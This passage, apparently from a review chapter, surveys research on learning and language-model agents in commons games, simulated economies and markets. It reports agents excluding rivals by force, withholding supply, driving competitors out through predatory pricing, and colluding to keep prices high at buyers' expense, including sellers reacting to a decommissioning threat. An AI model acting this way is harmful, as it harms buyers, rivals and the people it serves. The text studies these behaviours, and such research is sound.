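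The designers had given that agent an advantage, so the experiment shows what an agent does with a monopoly on force but not how it might get one. In a further experiment, the researchers gave all twelve agents the beam and varied the walls instead. The maps had four regions, and the researchers compared regions with a single, easily guarded entrance, regions with several entrances, and a map without inner walls. Inequality rose on the maps where exclusion was easier, because the first agent to learn how to hold a region took most of the reward for a long time.

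Some agent will always be ahead early on by luck, so Perolat and colleagues followed the most successful agent of the first 1,000 episodes through the rest of training. Whether it kept its lead depended on the map.

| Map | What happened to the early leader |
|---|---|
| Single entrances, equal regions | Large lead, which later faded |
| Single entrances, one richer region | Large lead, which lasted |
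| Several entrances | No lasting advantage |
| No inner walls | No lasting advantage |

On the unequal map, apples stood closer together in one corner and therefore grew back faster there. Learning early gave an agent a larger advantage on this map, and the others never caught up. This was probably because the early learner already held the best region and knew how to defend it, whereas late learners on the equal map could take a region as good as the leader's.

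Later test suites built territory into their environments. In *SocialJax*, the closed version of Commons Harvest has two rooms with one entrance each. The partnership version gives each room two entrances, so two agents have to cooperate to keep others out.

### Property or monopoly?

The learned territories resemble property in that the holder has a reason to conserve. An apple left on the branch will still be there later, and so will the apples it helps to grow. The same incentive made the lone agent on the small map harvest carefully. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), which introduced a large suite of multi-agent tests, applies this reasoning to a map with closed rooms. It recommends that as many agents as possible each capture a room and shoot whoever comes out of the corridor, so that they no longer depend on one another's restraint.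 Perolat and colleagues point to similar behavior in people, citing territories in real fisheries and laboratory experiments in which human players divided a simulated commons among themselves.

The first reason to call it monopoly is its effect on the excluded agents. With twelve agents and four regions, even a perfectly stable division with one holder per region would have left eight agents with nothing. In the run with one tagger, the holder's patch was healthy but the commons beside it was ruined, and the other eleven agents had lost access to part of the land without compensation. The English enclosures are a historical parallel. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) recounts that, between roughly the 1600s and the 1800s, wealthy landowners became the formal owners of most of the land they fenced, and commoners generally lost their traditional rights to use it.

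"Possession by force" would be a more accurate term here than "monopoly" or "property". A monopolist in the economic sense is a sole seller that can set its price, and nobody in this game sells anything. Property is a claim that other people recognize, whereas a territory here lasts only as long as its holder can hit intruders. Possession by force can protect a resource as well as property does, but conservation inside the territory is no evidence that the arrangement benefits the group, which depends on how many agents are left outside and what happens to the land they still share.

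People also have more options than open access and private territory. Communities often regulate a commons through membership, rules of use or access fees, as *A Model of Enclosures* (2023) describes. The 2017 agents had no way to agree on a rule. Language-model agents can do so in words, and those in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) often proposed excluding members but almost never passed those proposals.

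### Penalizing unequal outcomes

Researchers soon tried changing the reward itself. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed a model from behavioral economics in which people dislike both earning less than others and earning more. Each agent i learned from the adjusted reward

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

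where rᵢ is its own reward, the sums run over the other agents j, and e is a running total of an agent's recent rewards in which older ones count for less. The weight α sets the penalty for being behind and β the penalty for being ahead. The strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. With those weights, an agent in a group of five whose total is 2 while each of the others has 4 loses 10 at that step. If the positions are reversed, it loses only 0.1.

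They trained groups of five agents in Harvest and in Cleanup, the river-cleaning game from which CleanUp-lite derives. In both games, firing the beam took 1 reward from the shooter and 50 from the target, the same penalties that Mohamed and colleagues later used. Agents trained only on their own reward did badly in both games. In Harvest, making agents averse to being behind helped a great deal, and one such agent out of five was enough. It used the beam on agents that pulled ahead by overpicking, and they learned to hold back. This conserved the resource, but the group lost a huge amount of reward to the penalties.

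In Cleanup, aversion to being ahead worked. In groups where all five agents had it, two of them came to clean the river regularly. Aversion to being behind didn't help there, because an agent can learn from a fine to stop doing something, but fines don't make cleaning more attractive.

Hughes and colleagues also tested why the penalties worked. Overpicking brings immediate reward but does its damage much later, so agents have trouble learning that one causes the other. A penalty for inequality arrives at about the time an agent pulls ahead, so it can serve as an early warning. When the researchers delayed the penalty, its benefit disappeared, which supports this explanation.

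Hughes and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in the method. Agents averse to being ahead were easy to exploit, so nearly the whole group had to share the aversion. The designer also had to choose the right mix of agents. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) studied that problem in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* and found that agents trained in populations with varied social preferences learned policies that performed especially well and generalized better than those from uniform populations.

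Inequality-averse agents have done worse in later studies. The heavily negative returns that Mohamed and colleagues found in Commons Harvest came from agents of this kind. In *Fairness over Equality*, where agents earned different amounts per apple, the low earners in Harvest could not close the gap by behaving well. They stopped moving, and the high earners took the remaining apples. Both types cooperated when each agent's earnings were compared with its own past range, instead of with the others' raw totals, and weights were added for each type.

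Simple benevolence did better in Mohamed and colleagues' experiments. In one version, each agent's learning credited actions that left the others better off. These agents earned twice the collective return of ordinary PPO agents in Commons Harvest and picked their apples four times as late on average. Agents that received a share of the others' true rewards produced even more, but almost all of the extra apples went to a single agent.

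In these experiments, agents rewarded only for their own take overharvested when others could take whatever they left. They harvested carefully when alone, and usually did so when they could keep others out. Such agents will police a commons only if doing so raises their own reward, as it does when a beam removes competitors. They gain nothing from imposing a fine that lowers the shooter's reward by 1 and frees no apples. Rewarding agents for something besides their own take can produce restraint without exclusion, provided that the added reward does not itself encourage attacks. Inequality aversion, for example, can encourage them.

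## Hoarding: holding more than one uses

Agents in Gathering and the commons game cannot hoard in the strict sense, because neither game lets them store apples. An agent consumes an apple by picking it, so it can only get to the apples before its rivals or keep its rivals away from them. Agents can acquire or hold more than they use, and so leave others with less, only in a world where they can store goods or leave capacity idle.

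In multi-agent reinforcement-learning economies, learning agents have kept reserves, carried stock to trade, and held back supply to raise the price. There is hardly any evidence that they have learned to stockpile a good to keep it from a rival. People call all four behaviors hoarding, and the amount an agent holds does not show which one it is doing. Asking what would make the surplus useless to the agent helps to tell them apart.

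| Kind of hoarding | Example | Pointless if |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve against shortage | A hospital keeps spare drugs | Supply is certain |
| Stock for trade | A farmer carries apples to swap for bananas | Nobody wants to trade |
| Denial | A builder buys stone it does not need so that a rival cannot build | The rival's shortage brings the builder nothing |
| Withholding | A power company idles a plant to raise the price | Others replace the missing supply |

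### When withholding pays

Suppose the price of a good is 12 minus the number of units sold, and a seller holds 10 units, which cost it nothing and will be worthless tomorrow. If it sells all 10, the price is 2 and it earns 20. If it sells 6 and holds back the other 4, the price is 6 and it earns 36, the most it can get.

If a rival replaces the missing 4 units, total sales are 10 again, the price stays at 2, and the seller earns only 12 from its 6 units, which is 8 less than if it had held nothing back. Holding back 4 units raises the seller's earnings only if the rival replaces fewer than about 2.7 of them.

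Dividing the same 10 units among several sellers also weakens the incentive to hold units back, because a seller that does so loses sales while all the sellers benefit from the higher price. The table shows the outcome when each seller chooses the quantity that earns it the most, given what the others sell.

| Sellers | Each holds | Each sells | Total held back | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
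| 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

### Simulated economies with storage

In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Johanson, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind gave agents an inventory. Five apple farmers and five banana farmers share a map for 1,000 steps. An apple farmer harvests apples from a ripe tree immediately but has only a 5 per cent chance per step of harvesting bananas. It gets a reward of 1 for eating an apple and 8 for eating a banana. Banana farmers have the opposite skills and tastes, so both types do best by harvesting the fruit they are good at and swapping it for the other. Agents trade by broadcasting offers, and the game exchanges the goods when two nearby agents make compatible offers.

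The agents also face a hunger penalty: an agent that has eaten nothing for 30 steps loses 1 reward per step until it eats. Trained agents almost never incur this penalty, yet when the researchers removed it, trade practically disappeared. One reason is that an agent that has learned to eat fruit immediately has none to trade when it happens to make an offer. With the penalty, apple farmers learned to carry spare apples in case they got hungry, and could then discover that they could trade the spares for bananas.

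Another version had no hunger penalty, but farmers could harvest only their own fruit. At first they carried almost nothing. Trade still emerged, though later than with hunger, and the farmers began to carry extra fruit at about the same time. They used this surplus for trade and had never held it as a reserve. The result also suggests a second obstacle to trade in the version with neither hunger nor the harvesting restriction, where apple farmers spent much of their time slowly growing bananas for themselves and had few apples to offer.

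On a walled map with an apple-rich region, a banana-rich region and a neutral region with few trees, some agents bought fruit to resell. One banana farmer in the neutral region grew about 41 bananas per episode, bought another 45 and ate fewer than 4. It earned 1,289 per episode, while the two banana farmers there that bought no bananas earned 941 and 927. Its profit came from the difference in price between regions. It had only three or four of its roughly 85 bananas left at the end, so such a merchant might look like a hoarder only between buying and selling.

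Johanson and colleagues also tried the simpler actions of dropping fruit or giving it away, but their agents soon stopped using them. In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Garbus and Pollack (2023) got agents to trade by dropping food. Their four agents forage for fruits and greens by day, and a heavy penalty for being in the dark drives them to a campfire at night. An agent automatically eats a little of whatever it carries, and earns a reward of 1 per step if it eats both foods but only 0.1 if it eats one. For about 55,000 training iterations, the agents mostly waited out the night. Then they began to pair off, drop half a unit each and swap places to collect what the other had dropped.

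Agents in this game mainly used their surplus food for trade. When one food was more plentiful, agents with more of it than they could eat sometimes dropped it early in training without getting anything in return, because keeping it earned them no more than giving it away.

In one run, an agent had to give food away before it could trade. This agent, pink, had a patch of greens to itself, while the blue and orange agents shared a patch of fruit. At night, pink dropped some greens for orange and then traded with blue while orange collected them. When the researchers took control of pink and left out the gift, orange disrupted the trade by moving between the other two rather than by withholding food. Garbus and Pollack liken the gift to tolerated theft, a term from research on food sharing for cases in which those with plenty let others take some because they would lose more by defending it.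 Similar behavior appeared in three of ten later runs with unequal food supplies.

*A Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Study of Evolution of Communication and Teaching* (Dizaji, 2024) describes the AI Economist, a simulation by Zheng and colleagues in which agents gather wood and stone, trade them for coins in an auction, and build houses to earn income. A separate planner sets taxes. Some agents are better at gathering and others at building, so gatherers can collect more wood and stone than they use and sell the surplus to builders. An agent could in principle buy up stone to stop others from building, but the reported behaviors are specialization and gaming the tax system.

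### Generators and batteries that hold back

The clearest evidence of withholding comes from simulated electricity markets. A battery owner buys power when it is cheap and sells it when it is expensive, but each unit moved narrows the price gap the owner profits from. Suppose the price is 2 at noon and 10 in the evening, and each unit moved raises the noon price by 1 and lowers the evening price by 1. Moving 4 units closes the gap and earns nothing, while moving 2 leaves a gap of 4 and earns 8. A single owner would stop at 2, but many small owners would continue until the gap had nearly closed.

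Brock, Gadipudi and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Arbitrage in Electricity Markets*, found this pattern with 48 identical batteries divided among one to 48 owners. They started with policies that minimized the whole system's fuel cost, then trained them on the owners' revenue alone. When one owner held all the batteries, this training made them charge and discharge more slowly, which kept price swings wide and raised revenue but increased the system's fuel cost. With more owners, the results moved back towards the cost-minimizing ones.

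Brock and colleagues calculated each policy improvement from a mathematical model of the market, rather than having agents learn by trial and error, because they wanted to find the market's equilibria. Their result is good evidence that a revenue reward favors withholding when ownership is concentrated, but weaker evidence that an agent would discover withholding through its own sales. They also point out that withholding by batteries is hard to detect. A gas plant's costs follow from a public fuel price, whereas the cost of using stored energy now depends on what it could earn later.

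The evidence on trial-and-error learning is older. The 2022 review *Machine learning applications for electricity market agent-based models* describes a study by Bakhshandeh and colleagues in which generating companies using reinforcement learning learned to withhold capacity, which affected the market price.

Agents can learn to raise prices without withholding supply. In *Exploring market power using deep reinforcement learning for intelligent bidding strategies* (2020), generating companies with a large share of capacity in a model of the British electricity market learned to raise the price through their bids. A price cap of £150 per megawatt-hour removed this ability. The study left the option of holding back capacity for future work.

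In *PowerMarketJax* (2026), a suite of simulated power markets, generators learn to divide their capacity between energy and reserve, which is standby capacity that they also sell. A generator that offers less energy may therefore be selling more reserve rather than withholding capacity.

One remedy is a capacity market, which pays generators for making capacity available. A generator that withholds capacity can lose these payments as well as energy sales, so it has less incentive to withhold (*Incentivizing Investment and Reliability*, 2023). In the example with 10 units, a payment of 8 for each unit supplied would remove that incentive.

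### Ordering too much

Language-model agents that manage supply chains also acquire more than they need, but they do so in reaction to shortages. The usual test is the Beer Game, in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each order from the next firm up the chain. They pay for excess stock and for orders they cannot fill, and shipments typically take two weeks. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, found that agents sometimes overreacted to running out of stock by placing very large orders. The next firm then saw a surge in demand and could overreact too.

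A common error was to overlook goods that had been ordered but had not yet arrived. Suppose a firm has 4 crates, wants 12 and sells none. It orders 8, still sees only 4 the next week, and orders another 8. When both shipments arrive, it has 20. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) simulates players who reason at different depths and attributes the growing swings in orders to how they interact.

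Hoarding does not require a shortage. When customers bought exactly 4 units every week, the agents' orders still varied widely between runs, especially further up the supply chain. A simple budget limit on orders cut total costs by 25 per cent for agents using GPT-5 mini and 41 per cent for those using Llama 4 Maverick.

Long and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen-3 4B, by reinforcement learning. One model that learned from the experience of all four firms reduced the average cost from 1,585 to 952. Four separate models, each trained on its own firm's costs, did worse than the untrained model. In the shared model's best results, each decision was also rewarded according to the later costs of the firm that made it, but the model learned from every position in the chain. The comparison is therefore better evidence against training the firms separately than against rewarding them for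 their own results.

The firms in the Beer Game have no competitors and pay for their own excess stock, so none of this over-ordering is denial of supplies to rivals. Cui, Jiang and colleagues' *ShortageSim* (2025) simulates drug shortages with several manufacturers and a single buyer, which has no rivals either. When the simulated regulator warned of possible shortages instead of waiting for confirmed ones, the buyer's average stockpiling rose from 7.7 to 16.9 per cent, while total supply hardly changed. The buyer held this stock as a reserve, because running out cost it more than holding extra. It was a language model instructed to put patient safety first, so its stockpiling came from prompting rather than from training on a reward.

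When there are several buyers, it can be harder to tell whether one is holding stock for its own later use or to keep it from the others. Cui and colleagues cite research by Sterman and Dogan on buyers who stockpile because they expect total orders to exceed capacity. Such a buyer takes goods that others need, but would stop if it were sure of its own supply.

Agents can also request too much of a resource without storing any of it. In a test from *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), five agents share 20 units of computing capacity, and each requests between 2 and 8 units. The capacity covers exactly 4 units each, so the agents exceed it if they each request 5, though each may only be trying to secure enough for its own task. The paper treats this over-requesting separately from monopolization, in which a few agents capture most of the resource.

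### Why evidence of denial is thin

None of these experiments clearly shows an agent learning to stockpile a good to deprive a rival. But most offered little or no reward for doing so. In the campfire game, an agent gains nothing directly when another goes without food, and the Beer Game and *ShortageSim* have no competing buyers. The lack of examples is therefore weak evidence about markets where a rival's shortage would bring an agent more customers.

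Denying goods to a rival would also be hard to learn. An agent would have to give something up to get goods it does not use, hold on to them, and benefit only after its rival ran short. In the fruit economy, agents that could grow both fruits did not even learn to hold apples for a profitable swap until hunger gave them another reason to carry food.

In a direct test, two firms would compete for customers and could store the materials they need. Researchers could compare how much of a material one firm buys when its rival needs the same material and when the rival needs a different one, keeping the price and the firm's own risk of running out the same. If the firm bought more in the first case and neither used nor resold the extra, that would be evidence that it was trying to keep the material from its rival.

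## Monopolizing: simulated firms that drive out rivals

A seller can raise the price by withholding supply only if rivals don't make up the shortfall, so it can gain a great deal from having no rivals. Learning firms in simulated markets have driven competitors out by cutting prices, at least when their own costs were much lower. Others have come to dominate without attacking their rivals.

Market power is the ability to charge more than a competitive market would allow, and a small amount of it is very common. Monopoly power is a larger amount, which the US Supreme Court has defined as "the power to control prices or exclude competition". The US Department of Justice treats the difference as mostly one of degree, so a firm can have monopoly power without being the only seller.

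A firm can come to dominate by being cheaper or better than its rivals. It can also gain a lead that reinforces itself, as when a popular shop collects more reviews and the reviews bring more customers. Or it can harm its rivals until they leave. This is called predation when the firm gives up profit now and earns it back once the rivals are gone.

Simulations often blur these routes because a low price can serve all of them at once. Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov (2014), in *The Economics of Predation*, separate two motives for cutting a price. A firm may want the sale to make itself stronger later, for example by gaining experience that lowers its costs, and it may also want to keep a rival from getting stronger in the same way. They also quote a test by the economists Cabral and Riordan, under which an action is predatory if some other action would have left the rivals more likely to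 survive, and would have been more profitable had their survival not been at stake.

### When predation pays

Suppose a firm gives up 10 per period for four periods to drive out a rival, and then earns an extra 6 per period for good. With a discount factor of γ, it gives up

10(1 + γ + γ² + γ³) = 10(1 − γ⁴)/(1 − γ)

and gains

6(γ⁴ + γ⁵ + γ⁶ + …) = 6γ⁴/(1 − γ)

The gain is larger if 6γ⁴ > 10(1 − γ⁴), which means that γ⁴ must exceed 10/16, and γ must exceed about 0.89.

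| Discount factor | Given up | Gained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 29.5 | 12.3 |
| 0.90 | 34.4 | 39.4 |
| 0.95 | 37.1 | 97.7 |

Tagging a rival in an apple game also lowers an agent's reward at first and raises it later. But a tagged agent returns after a fixed time, whereas this example assumes that the rival never returns and nobody replaces it. If instead a new rival appears with a probability of 10 per cent in each period after the first period of monopoly, its arrival ends the extra profit. With a discount factor of 0.95, the expected gain would then fall from 97.7 to 33.7, and predation would no longer be profitable.

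The legal scholar Robert Bork and others have argued on these grounds that predation hardly ever happens. Rey, Spiegel and Stahl (2025), in *A Dynamic Model of Predation*, reply that potential entrants can anticipate an attack. In their model, an established firm faces one potential entrant after another. If entrants expect an attack, and one period of normal profit would not cover the cost of entering, they stay out. The established firm then keeps its monopoly however often potential entrants appear. If one period's profit would cover the cost, entrants come in, take the profit and leave when attacked. Predation is then profitable only if the gaps between entrants are long enough.

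The same market can sometimes settle into peaceful coexistence instead. An entrant that expects the established firm to tolerate it later may stay in the market through an attack, which makes attacking pointless. Learning agents would have to form such expectations from experience, so two training runs in the same market might end differently.

### Predatory pricing learned by trial and error

Pieroth, Petersen and Bichler (2025), in *Algorithmic Predation*, trained firms to set prices in a market that unprofitable firms have to leave. Three firms sell the same good for four rounds, and each starts with a demand, D, of 1. A round runs as follows:

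1. Each firm sets a price p, which cannot be lower than its own cost per unit, c.
2. It sells D − p units and earns (p − c)(D − p).
3. Its demand for the next round becomes D plus the average price minus its own price. A firm that charges less than average therefore gains customers, but only gradually, because habit or the trouble of switching holds some of them back.
4. A firm whose new demand is below its cost leaves for good, because it could no longer sell anything at a price that covers the cost. The remaining firms take over its customers.

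A simplified calculation shows how a firm can gain from this exit rule. Suppose one firm has a cost of 0.51, while its two rivals each have a cost of 0.80 and charge 0.80 in every round. The table compares two pricing plans for the low-cost firm.

| Prices in the four rounds | Total profit if rivals can never leave | Total profit under the exit rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51, 0.63, 0.77, 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
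| 0.51, 0.51, 0.51, then the most profitable price | 0.29 | 0.46 |

The plan in the top row is best if rivals can never leave. The firm sells at cost in the first round only to win customers, and both rivals survive. In the bottom row, each rival loses about 0.10 of demand per round. After three rounds, a rival's demand is 0.71, less than its cost, and it has to leave. This plan is predatory by Cabral and Riordan's test because it beats the top-row plan only if the rivals leave. Both plans start with the same price, so the opening price alone does not show whether a firm is trying to drive its rivals out.

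Each firm learned independently, and its reward was its undiscounted total profit over the four rounds. The researchers used PPO and an older method, REINFORCE, both of which adjust a policy directly so that prices followed by higher profits become more likely. Two firms always had a cost of 0.80, while the third firm's cost ranged from 0.42 to 0.95. The 1,200 training runs covered all costs, both methods, five random seeds, and versions in which firms could or could not observe demand, and four patterns appeared in the results.

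| Pattern | Third firm's cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Lowest | It drives out both rivals |
| Predation | Well below 0.80, for example 0.51 | It drives out one rival and shares the market with the other |
| Competition | Closer to 0.80 | All three firms stay |
| Marginalization | Well above 0.80 | The other two drive it out |

The third firm, whose cost of 0.51 was 36 per cent below its rivals' cost, at first charged little more than cost. One rival had left the market by the third round, and the two remaining firms then raised their prices. In the equilibrium of the same market without exits, the low-cost firm instead raises its price gradually from the start, while its rivals lower theirs slightly.

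No formula gives the equilibrium for the market with exits, so Pieroth and colleagues tested whether the learned policies were close to an equilibrium. They held two firms' policies fixed and searched a large set of alternatives for a better policy for the remaining firm. No firm in any setting could have earned more than 0.032 extra. When the third firm had a low cost, it earned at most about 5 per cent less than it could have. Its rivals fell short by at most 0.010, but they could have earned so little that this was up to half of their best possible earnings. The predator was therefore close to its best response, but it is less certain that its rivals were close to theirs.

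The researchers measured the incentive to predate by comparing each firm's profits with those in the equilibrium without exits. They subtracted the profit a firm gave up before a rival left from the extra profit it made afterwards. A firm that gave up 0.03 in each of two rounds and then gained 0.10 in each of the next two would score 0.14. The third firm's score was highest under dominance, lower but still positive under predation, and zero under competition. Under predation its rivals also had positive scores, because the one that survived gained customers from the one that left, so a positive score shows that a firm benefited from an exit but not that it caused it.

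Buyers often did better than in the market without exits. Their gain jumped when a cost advantage became just large enough to force a firm out, because the stronger firms then had to cut prices the most. With a still larger advantage, forcing a rival out required a smaller price cut and high prices began sooner, so buyers gained less. But the market closes after four rounds, so buyers never face a long period of high prices. A monopoly that lasted for years could easily reverse this result.

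The experiment provides good evidence that independent learners can discover predatory pricing without being instructed to harm rivals. But they discovered it only when firms' costs differed considerably, so predation here depended partly on having lower costs. When costs were equal, all the firms stayed in the market.

### Learning firms in a simulated economy

An earlier study, *Simulating the Economic Impact of Rationality through Reinforcement Learning and Agent-Based Modelling* (Brusatin, Padoan and colleagues, 2024), puts learning firms in a much larger market. It starts from an existing model of a whole economy, with 1,000 workers, a bank and 100 firms that make consumer goods. These firms normally follow fixed rules. For example, a firm that sells out while charging less than average raises its price, and one that has unsold goods while charging more than average lowers it.

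The researchers replaced between 1 and 20 of these firms with Q-learning agents. Each agent observed how its price compared with the average and how its output compared with demand, then adjusted its price and output. Its reward was its profit, or −100 if it went bankrupt, and its discount factor was 0.95.

The best strategy for a single learning firm depended on how many sellers each buyer visited before buying. When buyers visited only two, the firm produced very little and charged extremely high prices, because it could always find buyers who had seen few alternatives. When they visited five, it kept its price just below its competitors' and sold far more than they did.

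When buyers visited five sellers and all the learning firms shared one policy, one or two learning firms could undercut profitably. With three or more, undercutting stopped working. The learning firms instead produced moderate amounts at market prices, and their profits fell sharply.

Learning firms with separate policies kept their profits up for longer. Three of them could still undercut profitably. In larger groups, some firms undercut while others charged the market price. In groups of 15 or more, some firms charged high prices and sold little. On average, firms with separate policies earned more than firms that shared one.

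Brusatin and colleagues call the undercutting "dumping" and say its purpose is to eliminate competition. That goes further than their results, because the firm made high profits while undercutting and did not need rivals to leave. It gave up no profit that it had to earn back later, so this was not predation. The undercutting did make the rule-following firms more likely to go bankrupt, which made the economy less stable, although total output rose. When the learning firms charged market prices instead, output also rose, but the economy became more stable.

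### Dominance without an attack

In an early simulation with language models, a firm could take nearly the whole market because its early success led to more success. In *CompeteAI* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 ran two restaurants and played 50 customers for 15 days. The restaurants could change their menus, hire chefs and advertise, but could not directly interfere with each other. Customers saw each restaurant's score and earlier comments before choosing where to eat.

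In one run, most customers chose the same restaurant on the first day, partly because of its low prices and varied menu. They gave it an average score of 7.2, while its rival got 6.0. The better score brought in more customers, and the restaurant learned from their comments what to improve. The rival had few customers, so it received little feedback and could hardly tell whether its changes were working.

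Zhao and colleagues counted a run as winner-take-all if one restaurant held more than 80 per cent of the customers from the fifth day to the end. This happened in six of nine runs when customers chose individually, but in only one of six when they chose as families, couples, colleagues or friends. The researchers attribute this to groups caring less about reputation and being more willing to try something new. With so few runs, the difference is only suggestive. If grouping had no effect, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur about 8 per cent of the time.

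Food quality improved in at least one restaurant in 13 of the 15 runs, so customers could benefit from the competition even when one restaurant ended up far ahead. But a restaurant that leads because of its early reviews may stay ahead of a rival that has since become just as good.

*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), a newer simulation, found concentration even before any firm had a reputation. Its language-model agents chose freight carriers, and in every experiment they crowded onto a single carrier on the first day because they all had the same preferences. Showing each agent more carriers raised the measure of concentration from 0.26 to 0.43. Limits on carriers' capacity spread the orders out within days and gave work to newcomers without ratings. Telling the agents how much capacity carriers had also reduced concentration. This kind of dominance is little evidence of how the leading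 firm behaved, since it results from the buyers' shared preferences.

### Do the models build in their results?

A critic could object that predation appears in these simulations because their designers put it there. A firm can profit from a rival's exit only if the rules make unprofitable firms leave, and that profit is safest if no new firm can replace them. There would be no predation in Pieroth and colleagues' market without the exit rule, though a low-cost firm would still cut its early prices to win customers.

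Predation can also occur when re-entry is allowed. In the model of Rey and colleagues, it survives repeated entry as long as attacking costs little enough compared with the profit from monopoly. Besanko and colleagues also let new firms replace those that leave. Their two firms can start out equal, but each sale lowers the seller's future costs. They found equilibria that resemble predation under a wide range of conditions. In one of these, two new firms open with a price of −34.78, so they pay buyers to take the product. With the same costs and demand, the market also has an equilibrium with much milder pricing.

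Both studies calculated equilibria and did not train agents, so they show that predation can remain profitable when new rivals can enter, but not that a learning firm would discover it in that setting. Real firms seem to take future rivals into account. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes evidence that established airlines cut fares on routes that Southwest Airlines had become more likely to enter, before it had entered them.

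Fixed costs and permanent exit play a large part in the simulation in *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026). Five firms run by a language model sell the same good for 365 days. Each firm pays 2 a day in overhead whether or not it sells anything, and leaves the market for good when its cash runs out. In the main comparison, each buyer looks at three firms and buys from the cheapest.

| Model running the firms | Firms that went bankrupt | Average price relative to unit cost |
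|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 3.4 times |
| GPT 5.4 | 67% | 3.7 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.9 times |

The rules were the same for all three models, so the rules alone did not determine the outcome. They mattered more when buyers compared all five firms. More than 65 per cent of the firms then failed with every model, even when all the firms were instructed to keep their prices above cost.

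Some firms sold below cost, and prices were high after the bankruptcies. This may have been predation, but a firm that misjudged its costs and happened to outlast its rivals could also have charged more once they were gone. Letting bankrupt firms return would help distinguish the two explanations. A firm trying to drive out its rivals would then have less reason to undercut them, while a firm misjudging its costs would probably keep its prices too low.

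Karten and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a small model to keep the market stable. The survival rate of the ordinary firms competing alongside it rose from zero to 68 per cent after this training, with the same overhead and exit rule.

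## Collusion: raising prices with rivals instead of attacking them

Predation costs a firm money before it raises its profit. If all the firms instead keep their prices high, each earns more immediately, at the expense of buyers. An agent rewarded for profit can therefore have a reason not to drive its rivals out. Sellers collude when they keep prices above the competitive level under the threat that any seller who undercuts the others will be punished.

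Collusion benefits the rivals and harms buyers from the start, whereas aggression and predation harm the rival. Colluding firms still threaten to attack each other with a price war, but if the threat works, no firm has to carry it out. Firms that would punish a price cut may therefore charge exactly the same prices as firms that would ignore it.

### Competitive and monopoly prices

Many experiments use the market from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Two firms sell similar products that cost them 1 per unit, and they set prices at the same time in every period. More buyers choose the cheaper product as the price gap widens, and some buy neither if both are expensive.

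At the competitive price, neither firm can earn more in the current period by changing only its own price (a Nash equilibrium). This price is 1.473, which is above cost because the products differ. The monopoly price, which a single owner of both firms would choose, is 1.925. The table gives profits per 100 potential buyers, calculated from the market's demand formula.

| First firm's price | Second firm's price | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
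|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | 1.473 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| 1.925 | 1.925 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| 1.66 | 1.925 | 41.2 | 20.0 |

A firm that undercuts the monopoly price earns 41.2 instead of 33.7, a gain of 7.5. If the rival ignores the cut, the firm can gain again in the next period. But if the cut sends both firms back to the competitive price permanently, the firm earns 11.4 less in every later period than it would have at the monopoly price, and undercutting is profitable only if its discount factor is below about 0.4. Firms can therefore sustain high prices only if the punishment is credible and they put enough weight on future profits.

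Calvano and colleagues gave each firm its own Q-learning program, which chose among 15 prices after observing both firms' last prices. The programs could not communicate, yet they learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one firm to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Tran and Yu (2026) repeated the experiment in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*. The rival's price fell by 1.3 times the forced cut, and the firm forced to cut its price lost money.

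They also found that a forced price rise set off almost the same reaction. The programs had learned to react to any departure from the usual prices, which deters undercutting but is cruder than a rule that punishes only cheating.

### High prices without a threat

*Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) proves that Q-learners can also end up at high prices by accident. Suppose all value estimates start at zero, and all firms happen to charge the same high price throughout the exploration period. That price earns a profit, so its estimate rises, while the estimates for the other prices stay at zero. When exploration ends, each firm keeps choosing the price with the highest estimate and never discovers that undercutting would earn more. Economists call this spurious collusion, because the high price isn't maintained by punishing firms that undercut it.

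The same accident can also leave firms stuck at the competitive price. The proof gives a minimum probability for the accident, which shows that the accident can happen but not that it is common. Firms that explore for millions of periods, as in Calvano and colleagues' market, are unlikely to try only one price.

Language models may also reach unusual prices because they trade badly. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated economist Vernon Smith's 1962 experiment with language models in place of people. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers could each trade one unit per round, and the competitive price was $2.00. In the fifth and last round, the average sale price was $2.24 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, $1.82 with GPT-5.4 and $2.03 among Smith's human traders. The GPT-5.4 agents often improved their offers one cent at a time without ever reaching a deal.

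Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, treated one-cent price cuts by sellers as a possible signal that they wanted to cooperate. Five sellers using GPT-4.1 traded with five buyers in a market where the competitive price was $90. Sellers that could message one another reasoned more about coordinating and sold at an average of $90.52, compared with $87.71 without messages. Their total profit was lower, at 451 against 613, but the differences in price and profit are both within the uncertainty of the results.

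The average price rose to $96.26 when the "CEO" sent a message threatening to decommission sellers with poor margins, but profit was again no higher. The message also told sellers that management was tracking their average sale price, which would encourage them to hold out for high prices whether or not they were colluding.

### Forcing one price cut

Tran and Yu test for punishment by creating a price cut that would not otherwise have happened:

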